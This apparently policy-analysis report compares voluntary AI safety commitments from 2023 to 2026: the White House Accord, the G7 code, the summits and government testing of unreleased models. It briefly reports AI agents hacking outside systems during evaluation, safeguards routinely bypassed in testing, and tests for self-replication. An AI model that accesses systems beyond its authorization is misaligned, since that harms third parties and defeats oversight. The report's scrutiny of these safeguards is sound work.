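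Later that day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Senator Ted Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so this doesn't show how a majority would have voted. WLRN lists Cruz among the lawmakers planning to revive a different AI safety bill, so his objection isn't good evidence that he opposes all regulation.

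The White House lunch had 31 guests. Amodei had met Trump privately two days earlier, according to The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. The discussion went well beyond safety. Trump told reporters afterwards that the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition to data centers, for instance by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs.

It is unclear how much of the Accord's wording came from officials and how much from the companies, but the Accord contains less than Amodei had requested. His essay proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The Accord includes a weaker form of outside evaluation because the evaluators don't have to work inside the company. It doesn't limit the pace of progress and has no international element.

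Anthropic had also committed to embedded evaluators on September 12, and Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The Accord's promise of an outside evaluator added little to what these two companies had already offered. It may have been a larger concession for Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

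### The arguments over the Accord

Trump's main argument was about competition. He said he would never "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. He also argued that the government already has oversight because the Justice Department and the FBI can act against companies. Their powers may be limited, though, because the main US hacking law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. It is uncertain how a court would apply that law if an AI agent broke in without any employee intending it to.

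The signatories gave different reasons for their support. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. Huang made a business case, arguing that safety is how a company earns trust. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the job as done. Basu (2026) highlighted this contrast between Amodei and Sacks in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

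There is also a reasonable practical case for the Accord. Companies could begin this work immediately, while any federal law was months away at best. Auditors have little experience checking controls on AI agents, and legislators might learn from a year of trying different methods which ones to require. Crowell & Moring note that the Frontier Act shares many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation and stronger corporate governance, so companies that follow the Accord would be partly ready for the Act.

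Critics objected mainly to the lack of enforcement. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said beforehand that the meeting would be "an utter failure" if it did not lead to real guardrails. A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Two weeks before the signing, Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, warned that political delay would "prove very costly" (Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026).

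According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report supports the critics. If it is accurate, people at the company already saw a problem but lacked the power to make executives listen. The Accord partly addresses this by letting the internal team take its concerns to a board committee, but it doesn't settle whose decision stands if the committee and the chief executive disagree.

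Much of this dispute depends on what Congress would have done without the Accord. It probably wouldn't have acted in September 2026, so the Accord probably didn't displace an imminent federal law. A new Congress may be more willing to legislate in 2027, and the Accord could then do more damage by weakening the threat of legislation. But the signatories acknowledged in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, and legislators could quote that back to them.

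### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models stronger than the industry frontier (July) or than the company's own best (September) | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| When the main duties apply | At major public releases | During training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber threats; self-copying; bias | Biological, chemical and cyber threats; unintended access to outside systems |
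| Outside scrutiny | Experts red-team the model; outsiders can report flaws | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Internal oversight | A program against insider threats to model weights | A checking team and an independent board committee |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model in scope | None |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of signatories on standards |
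| Theft of model weights | Security measures and limits on staff access | No specific clause |
| AI-generated media | Watermarks or similar methods | None |
| Social risks and benefits | Research on bias and privacy; AI for major public problems | None |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulations cover the same issues | Applies whether or not a law requires it; codifying it later "may make sense" |

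The Accord's biggest improvement is that it covers training as well as deployment. The red-teaming promise of 2023 applied to public releases, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. A company could have kept that promise and still let its agents attack someone during testing.

The clause on hacking may also be the easiest for an outsider to check. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has a fair chance of noticing and strong reason to complain, which raises the probability of exposure that mattered so much in the earlier calculation. But the developer promised to implement controls that ensure its models don't hack, so after an intrusion it can still argue that its controls were robust and the failure was unforeseeable.

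The main 2023 promise left out of the Accord is public reporting. Researchers could read the promised model reports and point out what was missing, but a company can share an audit under the Accord with only its board. The 2023 promises may still apply because no federal regulations have replaced them, but none of the six companies restated them in the Accord.

### What the government has set up since

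On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Three other officials help run it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

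Trump introduced the Force as a sequel to the Accord, but he didn't ask it to check whether companies comply. In the post that ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reprinted, he gave it the job of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. It also manages the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Consumers and public interest groups therefore got an official way to join the discussion only after the companies had signed. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

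Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during Trump's first term. That background may matter because *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that he may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have had one for decades. Most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. An AI version with similar powers would give the Accord a way to punish members, but one that companies could leave at will would be more like the early Responsible Care program.

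The Force's most concrete step so far was a meeting with all six signatories on December 3, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attending on xAI's behalf. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the White House announced afterwards. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting their controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. By the same date, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee at each company meet and review its compliance with the Accord.

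These dates partly fill one of the gaps in the original text, and journalists can now ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date and no plan to publish the auditors' findings. It also left the first review of compliance to each company's own board.

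## What have the AI summits and the G7 added, and which countries were left out?

The G7 and the AI summits took promises that companies had first made to the White House and extended them to companies in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. They also produced a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, a public collection of company reports and a network of government testers. Most countries had no part in this work before 2026. More of them joined that year, but by then the companies' new promises had little to do with severe risks.

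### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. It has no power over companies, so its members can only agree on what a responsible developer should do and urge companies to do it. They did this in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published a code of conduct on October 30.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. Eight closely follow the White House commitments of three months earlier, including those on red-teaming, watermarks and research on the world's greatest challenges. The other three concern publishing risk management policies, helping to develop international technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. Copyright is a contentious issue for companies that train models on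 other people's writing. The White House text didn't mention it, and the G7 only "encouraged" companies to respect it.

Any organization may endorse the code, including a university or a public body, but it has no signatories, so it is hard to accuse a particular company of breaking a commitment. The G7 governments described the code as guidance until they developed more lasting rules, and promised to introduce ways of monitoring it.

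### The reports that companies send to the OECD

In 2024 the G7 gave the monitoring job to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies that collects data and drafts policy standards. The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies that summer and launched it in February 2025. Respondents answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

A report has seven parts, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. In them, an organization explains how it identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it tells the public, who is responsible internally and how it handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work benefits society. The first 19 reports showed that companies selling to consumers often published detailed information about their models, while those selling to other businesses tended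 to give it only to their clients. Few companies had working tools for verifying AI-generated content.

By November 30, 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports from about 44 organizations in 11 countries, including two reports from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. None of the reports came from China, Africa or Latin America. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all reported, but Meta, Nvidia and xAI had not, so half of the companies that signed the 2026 Accord were missing.

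The school is there partly because the OECD wanted smaller organizations to take part. In May 2026 it released a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, fewer than half had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, were among those that didn't. The pledge had no firm deadline, so they haven't broken it.

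The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. Publishing them still gives employees and researchers specific statements to compare with what they know, which makes a false answer riskier than a vague promise. But companies can avoid the comparison by not submitting answers.

### The closed session at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, along with the US and 26 other countries. On the second day, a much smaller group that did not include China met to discuss testing. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US took part, along with leaders from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

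The British government announced afterwards that the companies would no longer be solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe, but the agreed language was more cautious. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognized "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models, but the statement contains no promise by any company to hand one over. The governments planned to build their own testing capacity, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do this.

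They also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, and to help developing countries learn to test. These plans were the most useful parts of the statement for governments outside the session, although the statement set no date for either.

### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024 and announced the Seoul commitments on its first day. Sixteen companies made the commitments, and nine of them were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Cohere and all the American companies except xAI had already made the White House commitments,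 so Seoul added seven companies.

The hosts did not publish drafts, and it is unclear who proposed which clause, but some of the wording has an obvious origin. In one paragraph of the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that includes all eight White House commitments. The main new idea, a framework with thresholds for severe risk, came from the companies' own policies. Anthropic had published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind followed four days before the summit. These three had already done much of the promised work, while a company like Samsung or Zhipu had to write a framework from scratch.

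Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France about nine months later. The framework had to include risk thresholds, an explanation of how the company would keep risks below them, and a process to follow if a model reached one. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all.

The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. They could also leave out details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share these details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

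The Seoul commitments improved on the White House text in two ways. They cover any model that matches the most advanced existing ones, whereas the July 2023 text covered only models that surpassed them. They also include a named document and a deadline, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published its framework. It was much harder to establish whether the framework was any good and whether the company followed it.

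Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired a scientific report for the summit, called the commitments an important step but said regulation would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work with companies and researchers to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first step toward global standards. Shared thresholds would have given companies an outside standard to meet, but the declaration from the French summit contained none, which left each company to set its own.

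### The Chinese companies

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the commitments in Seoul even though its government did not join the ministers' statement. By February 2025 two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined, as had Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. One advantage of collecting promises directly from companies is that a company can take part even if its government does not.

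Most leading Chinese developers instead signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that they promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. An updated version in July 2025 extended the commitments to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

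This resembles what American companies promised in 2023, which suggests that the summits weren't the only way to spread such practices. Unlike American companies, Chinese developers of public chatbots already have to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, so the voluntary promises may matter most for catastrophic risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results.

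### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment and access to computing power. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration, but the US and the UK did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

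The two governments stayed out for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the declaration contained too little about security, while Vance worried about governments doing too much. In Paris, the companies made no new joint promise on severe risks, though some, including Nvidia and IBM, joined a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both the US and China endorsed the declaration, along with 84 other countries and two international organizations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The declaration is non-binding and contains no concrete commitments, which probably made it easier for the US to endorse it while rejecting global governance of AI.

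The companies' promises were more specific. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian developers among the signatories. They agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models more thoroughly in neglected languages and cultures.

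Neither promise mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said delegates had discussed such risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that none had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

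| Summit | Endorsed by | New joint promise by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None, but companies joined the session on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | None on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organizations | Share usage data; test in more languages |

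As the number of countries rose, the companies promised less about severe risks. Four summits are too few to show that wider membership caused this, and other factors may also have contributed. The US changed governments between Seoul and Paris, each host chose its own agenda, and companies were competing harder for customers. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the New Delhi and Paris summits as being as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

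### The network of safety institutes

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their safety institutes. These were the same governments that had attended the closed session at Bletchley. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine of its ten members came from that group, and the tenth was Kenya.

In its first joint test, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether different institutes would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters because if two institutes can't reproduce each other's tests, a company can dismiss the less favorable one.

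A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. A third examined AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes did not need the developers' cooperation. Governments learn little about unreleased models from joint tests like these, but a country outside the network could repeat them without asking anyone for access.

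In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American and British institutes had already done. The new name describes the joint tests quite well, and it also fits a network whose members measure risks but let others decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Which countries had no part

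In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley and Seoul statements. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none. Most of these were in the Global South, the term for the generally poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

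The count is a useful measure of formal membership, but it probably overstates how many countries had any influence. Rwanda and Nigeria, for example, count as participants because they signed the Bletchley Declaration, yet neither attended the session where governments and companies discussed testing.

Eighty-nine countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including Bangladesh, Nepal and Tanzania, which had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul statement. Only 75 countries were part of at least one initiative in 2024, so if the UN advisory body repeated its count and included the declaration, at least 14 fewer countries would be counted as excluded. (The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reported that about 118 countries took part in the summit, which is unrelated to the UN's figure of 118.) More than 100 UN members still haven't endorsed the declaration.

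In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize the evidence on AI without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In the Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favor and only the US and Paraguay voted against.

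These bodies give the excluded countries a place to speak and a source of evidence that no company or single government controls. But neither body has a mandate to negotiate commitments with companies, and the country with the most frontier developers opposed the panel. A government that joined the Dialogue in 2026 therefore had no more say over the contents of a safety framework than it had in 2024.

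### Small clubs or wide membership

Supporters of small groups start from speed. ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, typically revise a standard every five years, which is far too slow for frontier models. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three possible groups for setting safety standards, each built around the institutes:

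| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with those governments | Medium | Medium | High |
| A globally inclusive group | Low | High | Low |

These are Fort's judgments, not measurements, but the record since 2023 broadly supports the first row. The eleven governments at the Bletchley session later built most of the institutes, and the Seoul commitments followed within seven months.

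Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argued more bluntly to Perrigo that most countries' agreement isn't really necessary, because companies build frontier models almost exclusively in the US and, to a lesser extent, China. His argument about bargaining power explains why the US government can obtain promises from companies without consulting Kenya's, but it gives people in Kenya no reason to accept those promises.

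Small groups can also widen later, as the participants at Bletchley said they would, but so far they have done so slowly. The network of institutes started with one African member. Many more countries joined the declaration at the New Delhi summit, but it contained no commitments.

The excluded states' case for having a say is that their citizens also bear the risk. Suppose someone uses a model built in California to attack a bank in Ghana. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should consider its home government's evaluations and, as appropriate, that government's views on risk thresholds. The text defines the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, so Ghana has no role in deciding how much risk is tolerable, even though its citizens could lose their savings.

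Participation also seems to affect which problems companies work on. At the New Delhi summit, the first held in the Global South, developers promised better testing in neglected languages, which they had not done at the White House or in Seoul. The earlier omission was a gap in safety as well as fairness, since the network had found weaker safeguards in languages other than English.

But taking part doesn't guarantee much influence. France and Canada have belonged to every one of these groups, and their governments still worry about depending on American companies. At New Delhi, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that every government and hospital running AI needs control of its own "turn-on and turn-off button". Bengio told Nolan that countries that can't trust their partner should prepare a "Plan B". Building their own models may give these countries more leverage than another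 declaration would.

Fort proposes using different groups for different tasks. The Seoul group could set safety thresholds, the US and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents, and a global group could share methods for understanding how models work. This division makes sense for mostly technical tasks, but thresholds are harder to assign to a small group. Fort gives them to the Seoul governments because they have similar values and tolerance for risk, but a pandemic started with a model's help would also spread to countries that had never accepted that level of risk.

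## How do government institutes get to test unreleased models?

Developers give them access voluntarily. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both depend on agreements that a company is free to refuse. In June 2026 President Trump created another voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities, but the White House hasn't published its rules.

### A test from start to finish

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later published an account of the tests. This makes it a useful example, because little is published about many such tests.

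In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give the UK early or priority access to their models for research. Anthropic's memorandum with the American center followed in August 2024. NIST's announcement didn't include the text, so outsiders don't know how either side can end the arrangement. In practice, a company can leave by no longer offering its new models, and the institute can't force it to continue.

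Testers also need a version of the model with few safeguards or none, which developers often supply. The version meant for the public refuses many dangerous requests, so it is a poor guide to what the model can do. If a tester asks how to make a virus spread more easily and the public version refuses, the tester learns only that a safeguard worked once. Without safeguards, the model might give a correct answer or a wrong one, and either result shows how much it could help someone who got past the safeguards.

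For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes looked at biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't examine every step could miss a serious mistake along the way.

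The institutes described their testing period as limited. Neither government has published a minimum length for testing, and a developer preparing a launch has commercial reasons to keep it short. A short test can underestimate what a model can do, because testers need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out its best performance.

The testers then report to the developer, which can fix the problems and ask for another round of tests. OpenAI described one such case in September 2025. The American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used them to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

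Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. Four weeks later, the institutes published their finding that they could routinely get around the model's safeguards. Other models of the time had the same weakness, so the release wasn't unusually reckless, but customers could use the model before they learned the result.

A worse result would not have blocked the release either, because that decision belongs to the developer. Officials can still apply pressure without formal power. In spring 2026 Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview with 50 organizations. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself, and the organizations used it to find and repair their own flaws. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organizations, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security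 and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. Anthropic didn't say whether it would challenge their authority to limit the model's distribution.

A good test result doesn't prove that a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford University, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Government institutes don't rely on fees from the developers they test, so they avoid one conflict of interest that private evaluators can face. But they face the same scientific problem, and they also need the developer's goodwill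 to get access to the next model.

### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI date from the Biden administration. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the testing partnerships continued. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST says that by May 2026 the center had renegotiated its partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it didn't list the changed clauses.

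The agreements the center signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research as well as testing. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gathers their feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials could use secret information that they couldn't put into an ordinary test, such as details of how foreign hackers operate.

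Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The change was that officials wanted to know more about models before release, but the agreements gave them no new power over releases.

NIST also reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. The figure follows a sentence about tests before release, tests after release and other research, so it may include all three. Outsiders can't tell from this figure how many models the center examined before release, how long it had with each one, or how often a developer changed something as a result.

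### The British and American institutes compared

Both institutes sit inside government departments, and no statute entitles either to test a company's model. They differ mainly in resources. The American center, which AP describes as tiny, has $10 million a year, while UK AISI has about $80 million and said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff.

The British institute has also been more willing to publish. In December 2025 it released a report on trends in AI capabilities that drew on its tests of more than 30 models. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. The American center published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, and it worked with the British institute on the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026.

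| | UK AISI | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to unreleased models | None | None |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No figure in NIST's announcements |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete, director | No permanent director |
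| Publication of test results | Continuing | Stopped for at least some models during 2026 |

Britain is in a weak position because most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report that Mint summarized in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model.

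Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organizations, which would explain the decision whether or not the White House had asked for it. De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Britain still had access to some of the most capable models, but it now depended on the US government's cooperation as well as the companies', and a larger budget or better tests wouldn't change that.

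### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The White House invited AI executives to a May signing ceremony for the order in the Oval Office, then canceled the event after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days after the planned date, he signed a slightly different version in private.

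The signed order differed from the May draft mainly in how long the government could have a model. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The signed order set the limit at 30. The only other notable change, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), was that consultation now went through the commerce secretary instead of straight to the head of NIST. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry in an otherwise practically unchanged document.

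The order's full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
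2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, which receive the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. Suppose a company gives a model to some banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government's access could begin on August 2, 60 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and stay within the terms of the order.

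Because the order's test for a covered frontier model is based only on cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The developer could still give that model to the center under the developer's separate testing agreement, which covers more risk areas.

Lennett notes that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. Trump's order rules out that approach. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so an NSA designation does not prohibit a release. The clause doesn't bind Congress, which could still pass a licensing law, and a president can replace an executive order at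 any time.

This helps explain why people with different aims welcomed the same document. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but told Geo News that the government also needs the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Cooksey described the opposite worry, common in the industry, that a voluntary system will later become mandatory.

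### The framework that the White House kept private

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to release it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were also among the companies that would learn the details.

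The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CBS also reported that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and that no one had to publish test results or disclose which companies had taken part. The White House doesn't appear to have released the text since. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the assessment of models and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes.

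Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, sued for the framework under freedom of information law. The government released 132 pages of records with nearly everything redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein. The lawsuit continued.

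Security is a reasonable argument for keeping part of this secret. The NSA's tests may show which attacks the government fears most and which of its defenses it considers weak. A hostile government would learn from a published threshold how capable a model has to be to worry American officials. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then no longer measure its ability.

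This argument works well for the tests and thresholds, which the administration has classified, but much less well for the rest of the framework. Constantin reports that the framework itself isn't classified, and the order calls for it to cover topics including confidentiality, intellectual property and how a developer asks for a decision. Publishing the procedure for submitting a model would give an attacker little help. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios, says a White House official was asked about this and replied that the administration wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. In that reply, the official didn't identify any harm that publication would cause.

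A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A large company can find out early whether its next model is likely to qualify and plan the launch around a review. A small developer that publishes its weights has to guess, and it can't recall the model if it guesses wrong, because others may already have downloaded it. Axios noted that American allies also have to guess, even though the same models will be sold in their countries.

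Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". If officials favored one company or punished another, the public would have no written criteria to compare their decision with. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Some also worry that a voluntary review could in practice become an approval requirement. A company that sells to the government might hesitate to release a model over official objections, whatever the order says about licensing.

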